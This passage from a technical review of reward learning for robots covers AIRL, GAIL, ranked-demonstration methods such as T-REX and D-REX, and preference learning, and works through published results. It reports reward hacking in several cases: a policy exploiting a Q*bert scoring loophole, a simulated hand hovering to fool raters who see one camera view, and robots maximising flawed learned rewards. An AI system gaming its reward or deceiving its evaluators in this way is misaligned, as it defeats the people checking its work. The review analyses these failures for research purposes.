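Finn, Christiano and colleagues then showed that guided cost learning could work in the same way if the classifier's formula contained the reward. Their version, GAN-GCL, classifies whole trajectories, and it learned very little when Fu and colleagues implemented it. Small errors add up over a trajectory. If the reward network's output is too high by 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps, the total is too high by 10, which moves the classifier's output from 0.5 to 0.99995. AIRL therefore classifies one step at a time.

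### Why GAIL's classifier makes a poor reward

With enough data, GAIL's classifier approaches

D(s, a) = d_E(s, a) / (d_E(s, a) + d_π(s, a))

where d_E and d_π measure how often the expert and the policy take action a in state s. If the expert does something twice as often as the policy, D is 0.67 and the reward is 1.10. As the policy improves, the two frequencies become equal, and D approaches 0.5 for every state and action. The reward is then 0.69 whatever the robot does.

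A new policy trained on this classifier would get no information about the task. If success ends the episode, the policy would even learn to avoid success, because it receives a reward of 0.69 for every extra step. The robot that hovered beside the cube had the same incentive.

Stopping training early leaves some information in the classifier, but that information may not transfer. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that d_E and d_π depend on the dynamics of the training environment, so the reward does too.

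### How AIRL works

AIRL's classifier has a fixed form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / (exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s))

The program already knows π(a | s), the probability that the current policy takes the action, so the classifier can improve only by adjusting f. This function has two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward the engineer will keep. The h terms have the form of potential shaping and are meant to absorb any shaping that would otherwise end up in g.

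Training repeats four steps:

1. The robot runs the current policy and records its attempts.
2. The program adjusts g and h so that D is higher on the demonstrations and lower on the attempts.
3. It calculates a reward of log D − log(1 − D) for each recorded step.
4. An RL algorithm updates the policy using this reward.

The reward in step 3 simplifies, because both logarithms have the same denominator:

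log D − log(1 − D) = log[exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)] − log[π / (exp(f) + π)] = f − log π

(The background section of the paper prints this reward with the opposite sign, which would train the policy to avoid the expert's behaviour. The algorithm itself has the right sign.)

The policy's reward is therefore f plus a bonus, −log π, which is larger for actions it takes less often. The bonus keeps the policy slightly random, like the demonstrator that maximum-entropy IRL assumes. Fu and colleagues show that if the policy is optimal for the current f, step 2 changes f in the same direction as maximum-entropy IRL would, so the program doesn't have to calculate Z.

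When the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere, just as in GAIL. But in AIRL, D = 0.5 implies that exp(f) = π, so f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. This is the advantage of each action, Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of the state. If each action leads to one definite state, the advantage is

r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

which has the same form as f. Under the conditions of the disentanglement theorem, g must then equal the true reward r plus a constant, and h must equal V plus a constant.

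### One classifier output, worked through

In the small world described earlier, action L takes a robot from A to G and action R takes it from A to E. The true reward is 1 in G, γ is 0.9, and the episode ends after one step in G or E. A slightly random demonstrator with τ = 1 chooses L 71 percent of the time.

One solution that fits these demonstrations has g = 1 in G and 0 elsewhere, with h(A) = 1.24, h(G) = 1 and h(E) = 0. For action L, this gives

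f = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1.24 = −0.34

and exp(−0.34) is 0.71, the demonstrator's probability of choosing L. For action R, f is −1.24. Suppose the policy currently chooses L half the time. The classifier's output for L is 0.71/(0.71 + 0.5) = 0.59, and the reward is −0.34 − log 0.5 = 0.35.

The table shows how the reward changes with the policy if f stays the same.

| Policy's probability of L | D for L | Reward for L | D for R | Reward for R |
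|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.37 | −0.55 |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | −0.24 | 0.74 | 1.06 |

The rewards push the policy towards choosing L 71 percent of the time, where both rewards are zero. The engineer then discards the classifier and h and keeps g. Because g depends only on the state, it still works if someone swaps the robot's wiring. A version of f stored as one number per action (−0.34 for L and −1.24 for R) would fail after the swap, as the shaped reward did.

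One remaining practical problem is the constant in g, which is harmless only if the policy cannot change the length of an episode. With γ = 0.99, an extra reward of 0.1 per step can raise the discounted return by as much as 10 if the robot never finishes. Arnob adopts a remedy from an earlier method, discriminator-actor-critic (DAC), which also learns a reward for the state after an episode ends, so the constant applies whether or not the robot has finished.

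The other problem is forgetting. Early in training, the classifier learns that clumsy behaviour is unlike the expert's. Later the policy is no longer clumsy, so the classifier can lose this knowledge without making more mistakes. A new policy starts out clumsy and needs the knowledge the classifier has lost. Fu and colleagues add attempts from the previous 20 rounds to the classifier's training data, but they describe this as only a partial remedy.

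### The original transfer experiments

In each of their experiments, Fu and colleagues trained an expert on the true reward and gave AIRL the expert's demonstrations but not the reward. They then changed the environment and trained a new policy on the reward AIRL had learned.

The simplest environments had 16 states, four actions and random transition probabilities, with a reward of 1 for any action taken in one state. When g could depend only on the state, AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant, and a new policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under new transition probabilities. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered the advantage instead, and a policy trained on that did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

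In the second experiment, a point had to reach a goal in a maze. It had to go around the left side of a wall in the demonstrations and around the right side in the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward produced policies that reached the goal consistently. Rewards that depended on the action favored the old path, which now led into the wall. GAN-GCL scored −40.2 with a reward that depended on actions and −41.8 with one that did not, and a policy trained with GAIL scored −29.9. For comparison, the experts that Arnob later trained on the true reward scored about −7.4 in both versions of the maze.

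The last experiment used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forward. For the test, the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs.

| Method | Average score with two legs disabled |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on state-only AIRL's reward | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on GAN-GCL's state-only reward | −43.4 |
| New policy trained on GAN-GCL's state-action reward | −44.8 |
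| GAIL's policy, without retraining | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs, a movement that no demonstration had shown. None of the other methods, including AIRL with a reward that depended on actions, got the ant to move forward.

This is good evidence that a learned reward can produce new behaviour when the old behaviour no longer works. But the ant trained with the learned reward scored only 41 percent of what it scored with the true reward, and the true-reward score was itself probably low for this body. Arnob used a more efficient learning algorithm and averaged 1,089 on the disabled ant with the true reward, although the two setups may differ in other ways.

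The comparison with GAIL is also uneven. AIRL's reward was used to train a new policy in the changed environment, while GAIL's old policy was tested there without retraining. The result shows that retraining helps, but not that retraining with GAIL's classifier as the reward would have failed.

### Testing GAIL's classifier as a reward

Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, made the more direct comparison, though with ships rather than robots. They used records of 3,186 cargo and tanker voyages in the Canadian Arctic and divided the sea into hexagonal cells about 7 km wide. They learned rewards from some of the voyages, froze each reward and trained a new policy on it. They then measured how often the policy reached its destination on voyages by other ships.

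| Frozen reward | Destination reached |
|---|---|
| AIRL's g | 81% |
| GAIL's classifier | 62% |
| AIRL variant without separate g and h | 59% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL with a linear reward | 18% |
| None (random moves) | 9% |

GAIL's classifier was clearly useful as a reward, presumably because training had stopped before its output became 0.5 everywhere. AIRL's g did better, but the size of the gap is uncertain because each method had three training runs and GAIL's standard deviation was 11 percentage points. The test also provides little evidence of how much GAIL depends on the training dynamics, because a move in a given direction always led to the same cell.

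With the linear reward, the success rate rose to 39 percent during training, then fell to 18 percent as the policy learned to loiter in high-reward areas instead of reaching the destination. Yet when the researchers computed routes directly from each reward, without training a policy, the linear reward produced the most realistic routes, while the AIRL variant produced routes at least 12 times too long. How well a reward performs can therefore depend on the test, even on the same data.

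In an AIRL extension that learns separate preferences for each ship, the policy trained alongside the reward reached its destination only 4 percent of the time, while a new policy trained on the frozen reward reached it 59 percent of the time. McKinney and colleagues found the reverse with preference-based rewards, which worked for the policy trained alongside them but not for a new one. An engineer who discards a reward because its first policy performed badly could therefore be discarding a good reward.

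### What the state-only restriction costs

In ordinary imitation, nothing changes between the demonstrations and the test, so the reward does not need to leave out actions. Fu and colleagues compared AIRL with and without actions in the reward on four simulated bodies, with 50 demonstrations each.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |
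| AIRL with actions | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| AIRL, state only | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |

When its reward could depend on actions, AIRL imitated about as well as GAIL. Restricting the reward to states lowered its score by 2 percent on Swimmer, 12 percent on Ant and 52 percent on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner. An engineer who doesn't know whether the dynamics will change would have to weigh this loss against the benefit in transfer.

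The loss may not be inevitable. Arnob tried four versions of AIRL with a different learning algorithm. The version that imitated best used a state-only reward and trained the policy directly on g instead of on f − log π. Arnob chose it after only one run per version, but then tested it on four simulated bodies with ten runs each. It did better than DAC on two and about as well on the other two.

### The learning algorithm affects the reward

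AIRL can use any RL algorithm to update its policy. On-policy algorithms, such as PPO and the one Fu and colleagues used, learn only from the current policy's attempts and then discard them. Off-policy algorithms, such as SAC, store old attempts and reuse them, so they usually need far fewer new ones.

Arnob's version used SAC. It solved the changed maze, though with very uneven results, and failed on the disabled ant. Arnob suggests that the particular changes to the ant's legs may have suited the original method. Unlike the original method, his version continued training the old policy, which explores less than a new one. Starting episodes from random points along an expert's path improved the maze results.

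In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) learned the reward with either PPO or SAC, then trained a new policy with either one. They tested all four combinations on five changes, three to mazes and two to the ant, with five runs each. Learning the reward with PPO and the new policy with SAC worked best overall, and nearly as well as training on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy.

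This result helps explain the earlier failures, since several studies that reported poor transfer had used SAC to learn the reward. It also held when the researchers took the PPO reward from six different points late in training, so it did not depend on choosing one favorable point.

The reason is less clear. Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that SAC's bonus for random behaviour leaves a trace of the expert's policy in the reward. But their proof assumes an expert who gets no such bonus, and AIRL's reward, f − log π, includes one even when the policy is trained with PPO.

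### The random-matrix argument

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue instead that off-policy algorithms make learning unstable because they must reweight old attempts by the ratio of the current policy's probability of an action to the old policy's. This ratio varies, which adds noise to every update. The argument applies to algorithms that use these weights, but SAC normally doesn't use them.

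The same paper also replaces the condition that all states be linked with a condition on P, the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the expert is acting. The proposed condition is

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

where I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. The researchers then ask how often this is true when nobody knows P. They draw the transition probabilities at random and use random matrix theory, which describes the typical properties of very large matrices. With many states, the condition almost always holds. They conclude that poor transfer is the fault of the learning algorithm and not of AIRL's design.

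The condition is not sufficient, however. In the earlier case, the robot lands in a random state whatever it does, so demonstrations reveal nothing about the reward. With two states, every entry of P is 0.5, P − I has rank 1, and the condition still holds.

The condition does not detect this because P averages over the expert's actions, while IRL uses the differences between them. The proof sets the unknown right-hand side of an equation to zero. So the random-matrix result does not show that AIRL's rewards usually transfer, and the case against learning rewards with SAC depends on the experiments.

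### Splitting a task into parts

*oIRL* (2020) extends AIRL to tasks with several stages. It learns a few smaller policies, called options, each with its own reward, and another policy that chooses between them. In one test, an ant had to push a block out of the way and then walk to a goal. After the researchers doubled the length of the ant's legs, AIRL scored 0.02 out of about 1, while oIRL with four options scored 0.55. On a simpler walking task with the same long legs, both methods did much worse than a policy trained on the true reward, which scored 142.9. AIRL scored −11.6 and oIRL with four options scored −1.7.

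The researchers got these scores by moving the original policies to the new bodies without retraining them. The scores are evidence that a policy made of options copes better with change, but they don't test whether the learned rewards transfer. This is also true of the AIRL scores, so they aren't evidence that AIRL's reward failed.

### Adversarial rewards on physical robots

AIRL needs a lot of interaction with the environment. In tests by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, it took about nine million steps to learn the ant's reward. At 20 commands a second, that would take 125 hours of continuous movement.

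Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, trained related methods on two robot arms, using camera images without any record of the demonstrator's actions. They left AIRL out of the physical tests because it had almost no success in simulation. Like AIRL, their method, MPAIL2, learns a reward by contrasting demonstrations with the robot's attempts. The main differences are that MPAIL2 reuses all past attempts and learns to predict the results of actions, so that the robot can plan ahead using the current reward.

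The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs per task. "Best" refers to the best saved version of the policy, which the researchers identified afterwards.

| Task | MPAIL2, best | MPAIL2, last | Without planning, best | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 100% | 62% | 64% | 94% |
| Pick and place | 82% | 68% | 16% | 12% |
| Put a mug on a plate | 55% | 35% | 4% | 34% |

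Learning to pick and place took less than 40 minutes, and the robot learned to try again after a missed grasp, which cloning did not teach it. This is a large improvement on what AIRL required. But policies often got worse late in training, and someone without success labels would not know when to stop. The final policies clearly beat cloning on only one of the three tasks.

Han and colleagues also transferred MPAIL2 to related tasks, such as pushing the block in the opposite direction. The robot reached its best performance after 20 minutes, compared with 50 when starting from scratch. The reward continued to change along with everything else, so the experiment shows that earlier training saves time, but it doesn't show that a fixed reward can train a new policy.

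These results are in tension with the advice to learn rewards with PPO. In simulation, a version of MPAIL2 that learned only from current attempts did much worse than the full method, so reusing old attempts seems necessary on a physical robot. But in the simulated transfer tests, rewards learned without reuse did better. Testing whether this matters for MPAIL2 would require freezing its reward and training a new policy on it, perhaps with a heavier block.

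### Changes that the experiments did not include

In AIRL's transfer tests, the robot had to reach a place or move in a given direction. It never had to press gently or save effort, which a state-only reward may be unable to express. For the maze and the ant, Fu and colleagues also restricted g to a linear function of the state, which can reward forward speed but cannot represent the distance between a gripper and a cube.

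AIRL's maze and ant tests used simulated experts trained on the true reward, so they don't show how well AIRL learns from careless or inconsistent people. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) notes that AIRL is not designed for a mixture of good and bad demonstrators.

The researchers chose only a few changes by hand: a wall on the other side, two weak legs, and longer legs. They did not search for the change that would harm performance most, so a reward that passes these tests might still fail on a slightly slippery floor.

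### Two meanings of "adversarial"

The word "adversarial" in AIRL's name refers only to its classifier, which compares the policy's behaviour with the demonstrations. The classifier does not push the robot, change the floor or search for situations in which the reward fails. AIRL's ability to transfer comes from separating g from h, and even a perfect classifier would not add protection against a worst case.

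In robust RL, by contrast, the adversary is an opponent that interferes with the robot during training. Viano and colleagues applied this idea to IRL in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2021). They prove a limit on how much performance a learner can lose as the difference between its dynamics and the expert's grows.

Their method turns the learner's problem into a game between the robot and an opponent. At each step, the robot carries out its own action with probability α and the opponent's with probability 1 − α. The opponent chooses the action that most reduces the robot's return. The program alternates between solving this game and adjusting the reward to fit the demonstrations, as maximum-entropy IRL does.

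This encourages caution. Suppose an arm carries a cup for eight steps along the edge of a table, with α = 0.9. If one step in ten were a random move in one of four directions, the cup would go over the edge 18 percent of the time. If an opponent controlled those steps and always pushed towards the edge, the cup would go over 57 percent of the time. A policy trained against the opponent will therefore keep further from the edge than one trained with random disturbances.

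In tests on finite and continuous problems, the robust method performed more steadily than ordinary maximum-entropy IRL when the learner's dynamics differed from the expert's. Someone still has to choose α, and a stronger opponent makes the policy more cautious even where caution is unnecessary. The opponent can interfere only through actions the robot could take, so it cannot imitate some changes, such as a new wall. Training against the opponent also does not test whether the reward is right. If the learned reward is high for hovering beside the cube, the policy will learn to hover there despite being pushed.

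## Experiments with imperfect demonstrators and raters

People who teach robots are usually less skilled than the simulated experts in AIRL's tests. Several methods allow for this by inferring what the demonstrator was trying to do from information about which attempts were better. The resulting policies often outperform the demonstrator, but mostly in simulation and on tasks with a simple true reward.

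### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX). It starts with a set of poor demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best:

1. The program picks two demonstrations and takes a clip from each.
2. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train a reward network, as if a rater had preferred the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration.
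3. After thousands of such pairs, an RL algorithm trains a new policy on the network's output.

Suppose three demonstrations move a robot forward by 1, 2 and 3 metres, and are ranked by distance. A reward for forward speed fits this ranking and gives a higher score to a robot that covers 10 metres, so a new policy can surpass all three demonstrations. But a reward for anything else that increased with distance also fits the ranking. If the robot leaned further forward in the better attempts, a reward for leaning would fit just as well, and a robot could earn it by falling over.

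Brown and colleagues took demonstrations from partly trained policies. On the simulated HalfCheetah and Hopper robots, policies trained with T-REX travelled further than the best demonstration, whether the demonstrations were very poor or only fairly poor. On the four-legged ant, the T-REX policy did worse than the demonstrator when trained on the better of two sets of demonstrations. T-REX learned only part of the reward for all three robots, because the penalty for effort was written by hand.

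T-REX outscored the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout, for example, it scored 221, while the best demonstration scored 32. In the eighth game, Hero, it scored 0 and the best demonstration scored 13,235.

T-REX tolerates some ranking mistakes. On Hopper, it still worked well when about 15 percent of the pairs were in the wrong order. Crowd workers also compared videos of the Atari demonstrations, and the most common of six answers was used for each pair. Depending on the game, these answers agreed with the true score on 63 to 88 percent of pairs. With these answers, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

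### Making rankings by adding noise

Disturbance-based reward extrapolation (D-REX) generates its own rankings instead of asking a person for them. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, first train a policy to copy the demonstrations by behavioural cloning. They then make copies that take a random action on some fraction of steps. D-REX assumes that more randomness means worse performance, so it ranks the copies' attempts by noise level and passes the ranking to T-REX. For the simulated robots, it turned a single demonstration into 100 ranked attempts, five at each of 20 noise levels.

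D-REX outperformed the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. HalfCheetah's true return rose from 188 to 973 and Hopper's from 1,168 to 2,072, although Hopper's results varied widely and GAIL did better there, with 2,700. In the game Q\*bert, the score rose from 850 to 22,544 because the policy used a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean it played better than the demonstrator.

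The same paper gives a condition under which the new policy is certain to beat the demonstrator. The demonstrator's return must fall short of the optimum by more than

2e / (1 − γ)

plus a term for imperfect policy training, where e is the learned reward's largest error in any state. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so the highest possible return is 100. If e is 0.01, the formula gives 2, and many demonstrators would fall short by more than that. If e is 0.5, it gives 100, which no demonstrator can exceed. A reward that is accurate almost everywhere but badly wrong about one state therefore gets no guarantee.

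D-REX can also reward a demonstrator's consistent bad habits. The nervous operator described earlier pauses beside the cube before every grasp, so the cloned policy will pause there too. With added noise, the arm reaches the cube less often and so spends less time beside it, and D-REX could learn a reward that favors pausing. A person ranking real attempts could avoid this by putting those with the shortest pauses first.

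*Imitating the Imperfect* (November 2026) raises the related objection that performance in complex tasks may not fall steadily as noise increases. It proposes inferring each demonstrator's skill from a mixed set of recordings, without rankings or artificial noise.

### Fitting how performance falls with noise

D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels and ignores their size. If the levels are 0, 1 and 100 percent, its training objective puts the return of the 1 percent attempt halfway between the other two, although a robot that makes one random move in a hundred would usually do almost as well as one that makes none.

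Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, measured the real relationship in five Atari games and five simulated control tasks. An S-shaped curve fitted it almost perfectly, with an average R² of 0.996, compared with 0.812 for D-REX's assumption. Their method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), uses this curve as follows:

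1. AIRL learns an initial reward and policy from the demonstrations.
2. The program runs the policy at several noise levels η and scores each attempt with the initial reward.
3. It fits an S-shaped curve, σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀, to the scores.
4. It trains a new reward network so that the total for each attempt matches the curve at that noise level.
5. An RL algorithm trains a new policy on this network.

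AIRL's initial reward is most reliable for behaviour like the current policy's, so it may misjudge very noisy attempts. The researchers therefore also tested Noisy-AIRL, which adds noise to the policy during AIRL training.

| Simulated robot | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

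On Ant, SSRR needed both the curve and Noisy-AIRL. Its reward had a correlation of 0.97 with the true reward, but this fell to 0.62 with ordinary AIRL and to 0.20 when D-REX's rankings replaced the curve on the Noisy-AIRL attempts. On Hopper, D-REX's rankings reached 0.88 with Noisy-AIRL attempts, close to SSRR's 0.94, so most of the improvement there came from better data.

These scores are probably higher than an engineer should expect, because the best runs were chosen using the true reward, which an engineer who needs to learn a reward would not have. The researchers learned each reward five times and trained a policy on the one that best matched the true reward. The T-REX and D-REX results are likewise the best of three training runs.

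SSRR is also one of the few methods of this kind tested on a physical robot. The researchers guided a Sawyer arm by hand through five weak topspin strokes in table tennis. The SSRR policy returned the ball 75 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for AIRL. Its returns were 32 percent faster than the demonstrations. The paper also reports 40 percent more topspin, but the downward acceleration used to measure spin, which includes gravity, rose by only 14 percent. Both the speed and spin comparisons exclude the 25 percent of strokes that failed.

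A year later, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, identified two weaknesses of random noise. Its effect depends on when it occurs, since a random movement may be harmless in mid-air but ruin a grasp. It also produces only some of the ways a task can be done badly. Chen and colleagues tried more systematic ways of making a policy worse, and the learned rewards matched the true reward at least as well as SSRR's did.

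### Separating the task from the demonstrator's style

Demonstrators can also differ because they prefer different ways of doing a task. If one operator approaches a cube from the left and another from the right, a single reward may favour one side or mix the two. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, give each style its own reward with a shared part:

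reward for style i = task reward + αᵢ × style reward i

Their method, multi-style reward distillation (MSRD), trains an AIRL classifier and a policy for each style, and penalises large style rewards. If both operators' demonstrations imply a reward of 3 for lifting the cube, putting the 3 in both style rewards incurs the penalty twice, while putting it in the task reward incurs none. The preference for left or right has to stay in the style rewards because the operators don't share it.

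The researchers tested this with 20 ways of balancing a simulated pendulum, such as leaning it slightly left or right, and with a Hopper that either hopped or crawled. The learned task reward correlated with the true reward at 0.998 for the pendulum and 0.94 for Hopper. AIRL, which learned one reward from all the styles together, reached 0.51 and 0.89. The advantage in recovering the pendulum styles themselves was smaller (0.78 against 0.64) and only just significant in a one-sided test.

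Ten graduate students then guided a robot arm through three table-tennis strokes: push, slice and topspin. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83 percent of the balls, and with topspin it returned 90 percent. The true reward was unknown, so the researchers tested the learned one by altering some recordings to make the return look like a failure. The task reward dropped from 1.48 to 1.28 on average, which suggests that it partly reflects where the ball goes.

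This method separates individual differences from the task reward, but it cannot distinguish a shared goal from a shared mistake. If every operator pauses beside the cube, the task reward will include the pause. The experiments also made the problem easier, because the program had a label for the style of each demonstration and the researchers kept only successful strokes.

### Demonstrators with different bodies

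A person's hand and a robot's gripper move differently, so a robot often can't copy a person's actions, but it may still be able to learn a reward from video of the person. *XIRL* (2021) does this by training a neural network to turn each video frame into a list of numbers, so that frames from the same stage of a task get similar lists even when the bodies differ. The reward increases as the list for the robot's current frame gets closer to the average list for the final frames of the demonstrations. In simulation, the researchers learned the reward from three differently built agents and used it to train a fourth. This reward worked significantly better than the other learned rewards they tried.

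*Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos* (Chen, Nair and Finn, 2021) used a much more varied collection of videos, in which ordinary people handle objects in many different places. Its classifier, the Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator (DVD), is trained on these videos and a small number of robot videos from one environment to predict whether two videos show the same task. To give the robot a new task, someone supplies a video of a person doing it. The robot then uses a second model to predict what it would see after various action sequences, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video best matches the person's.

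Adding the human videos improved task success in unseen environments and on unseen tasks by 15 to 20 percentage points over training on robot videos alone. DVD could also guide a physical WidowX200 arm through an unseen task in an unseen environment, given one human video. These results are good evidence that varied data helps a reward work in new surroundings. They are weaker evidence that the reward would stay reliable under heavy optimization, because the robot chose among a limited number of predicted videos instead of training a policy for thousands of episodes. The classifier also learned from pairs of different tasks, so it had little training in distinguishing a closed drawer from a nearly closed one.

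*XIRL* assumes that every demonstration succeeds. If three of ten videos end with a block 40 cm from its target, and the network's output reflects only that distance, the average final frame corresponds to a block 12 cm away. A robot would then get the highest reward by stopping short of the target. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, 2024) confirmed that *XIRL* performs poorly when demonstrations vary in quality. The paper tested several remedies based on human judgments, including learning a reward from comparisons between differently built robots and grouping the videos by quality before matching their frames. Rewards learned with human feedback often transferred to a new body, but worked less well than rewards learned from good demonstrations alone.

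### A rater who sees only one camera view

Comparisons help only if the rater can see what matters. In a 2017 experiment by Christiano, Amodei and colleagues, a simulated hand hovered between the camera and the object. Dharna and colleagues explain that the raters saw the scene from a single angle.

If a real grasp and a fake one look the same, raters will choose each about half the time, and the Bradley–Terry formula will give both the same total reward. Training then doesn't push the policy toward the real grasp, which takes much finer control, until raters can tell the two apart, for example with the added depth cues.

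### High learned reward, low true reward

Perfect raters don't guarantee a good reward either. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) used a program to compare attempts by their true reward, so every comparison was correct. The attempts came from a trained policy with varying amounts of noise, as in D-REX. The researchers used 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks: moving a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching a patient's itch.

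The learned rewards scored the better of two new attempts higher 97 percent of the time for Reacher, 98 percent for feeding and 93 percent for scratching. The table shows how policies trained on these rewards performed.

| Task | Policy trained on | Learned reward | True reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| Reacher | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
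| Feeding | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| Feeding | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Scratching | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| Scratching | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

In every task, the learned reward gave the poor policy trained on it a higher score than the good policy, so more RL training would not have helped.

The feeding robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind their head. In nearly all the recorded attempts, the spoon was in front of the face, where moving it backward also brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward function rewarded moving the spoon backward instead of bringing it closer. If the spoon's position is −10 cm in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and 10 cm behind it, a reward equal to the position and a reward for closeness rank all positions in front of the face in the same order, but the first is highest behind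 the head and the second is highest at the mouth.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun because the learned reward favored speed. Fast movement was slightly correlated with good attempts in the data, so the reward gave it a small positive weight. During RL, the arm reached speeds that the comparisons had never included, and the bonus grew with them. For example, a bonus of 0.01 per unit of speed adds 0.05 per step at a speed of 5, but 1 per step at a speed of 100.

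### Distractors, mistakes and missing information

Tien and colleagues then varied the data to see what made these failures worse. Some inputs were distractors, which had no effect on the true reward. For Reacher, these included the angles and speeds of the joints. Performance improved almost in proportion to the number of distractors removed. Removing them did not help with feeding, because the learned reward misused an input that matters to the task, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

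The researchers also simulated imperfect raters. One sometimes chose the worse attempt when the two were close in quality, which made fewer than 3 percent of the labels wrong. Another skipped pairs in which both attempts were bad. With either rater, the learned reward was at least as accurate on test comparisons as with a perfect rater, but the policies trained on it were far worse. The rater who skipped pairs gave no wrong answers, so missing comparisons can be as harmful as mistaken ones.

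Hiding information from the reward network had a similar effect. In one feeding setup, policies succeeded 97 percent of the time when the reward network could observe the food. When it could not, success fell to 4 percent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The policy itself did not need to observe the food, since one trained on the true reward without this information still succeeded 99 percent of the time.

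Scratching was hard to learn even when the network had all the information. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network did not learn this combination of conditions, but performance improved greatly when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had occurred.

Several obvious remedies failed. On Reacher, increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the learned reward's test accuracy from 94 to 97 percent but lowered the policy's true return from −13 to −43. Penalising the policy for behaviour unlike the training data made performance worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty as well. The researchers also added comparisons of the latest policy's attempts over 50 rounds, but the policy still performed badly even though the learned reward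 had a low test error.

T-REX and its successors succeeded on different tasks, so their results do not necessarily conflict with these. On HalfCheetah, a reward learned from at least 7,140 comparisons scored the good policy about as high as the policy trained on it, or higher. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of HalfCheetah's true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. The ranking methods got their best robot results on similar running and hopping tasks, so beating the demonstrator there is weak evidence that the same methods could learn to feed or scratch a patient.

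### Choosing comparisons that expose a false clue

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid worlds, each with a misleading clue. In one, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. Agents in the recordings usually stop at the goal, so still water usually means they have arrived. A reward network that relies on the water will also reward standing still away from the goal.

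IMPEC tries to learn more from a limited number of questions. It picks the recorded attempt that should most reduce the network's uncertainty and asks a rater to place it in a complete ranking. With 15 attempts already in order, four questions are enough to place another one, and its position then provides 15 comparisons. But one wrong answer can make many of those comparisons wrong. If the new attempt is really the best and the rater places it below the middle one, eight of the 15 will be wrong.

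In a world where the agent also had to avoid lava, IMPEC averaged a return of 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. The difference came mostly from how often each method learned the false clue. IMPEC had a higher average than ordinary preference learning in all six worlds, but the researchers describe the statistical evidence, from five runs each, as not particularly strong. Every method did badly in a world where the agent had to find the right door.

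IMPEC can choose only from the attempts already recorded. If none of them shows an agent standing still away from the goal, ranking them cannot show that the water is irrelevant. Someone has to record such an attempt, just as someone would have to give the feeding robot's reward network an example with the spoon behind the patient's head.

*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys newer methods that replace the human rater with a vision-language model. The model compares images of the robot, and a reward network learns from these comparisons. The model can make far more comparisons than a person could, but it still relies on camera images, so a hand that blocks the view of an object could mislead it too.

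## Visual reward models and how well they score robot behaviour

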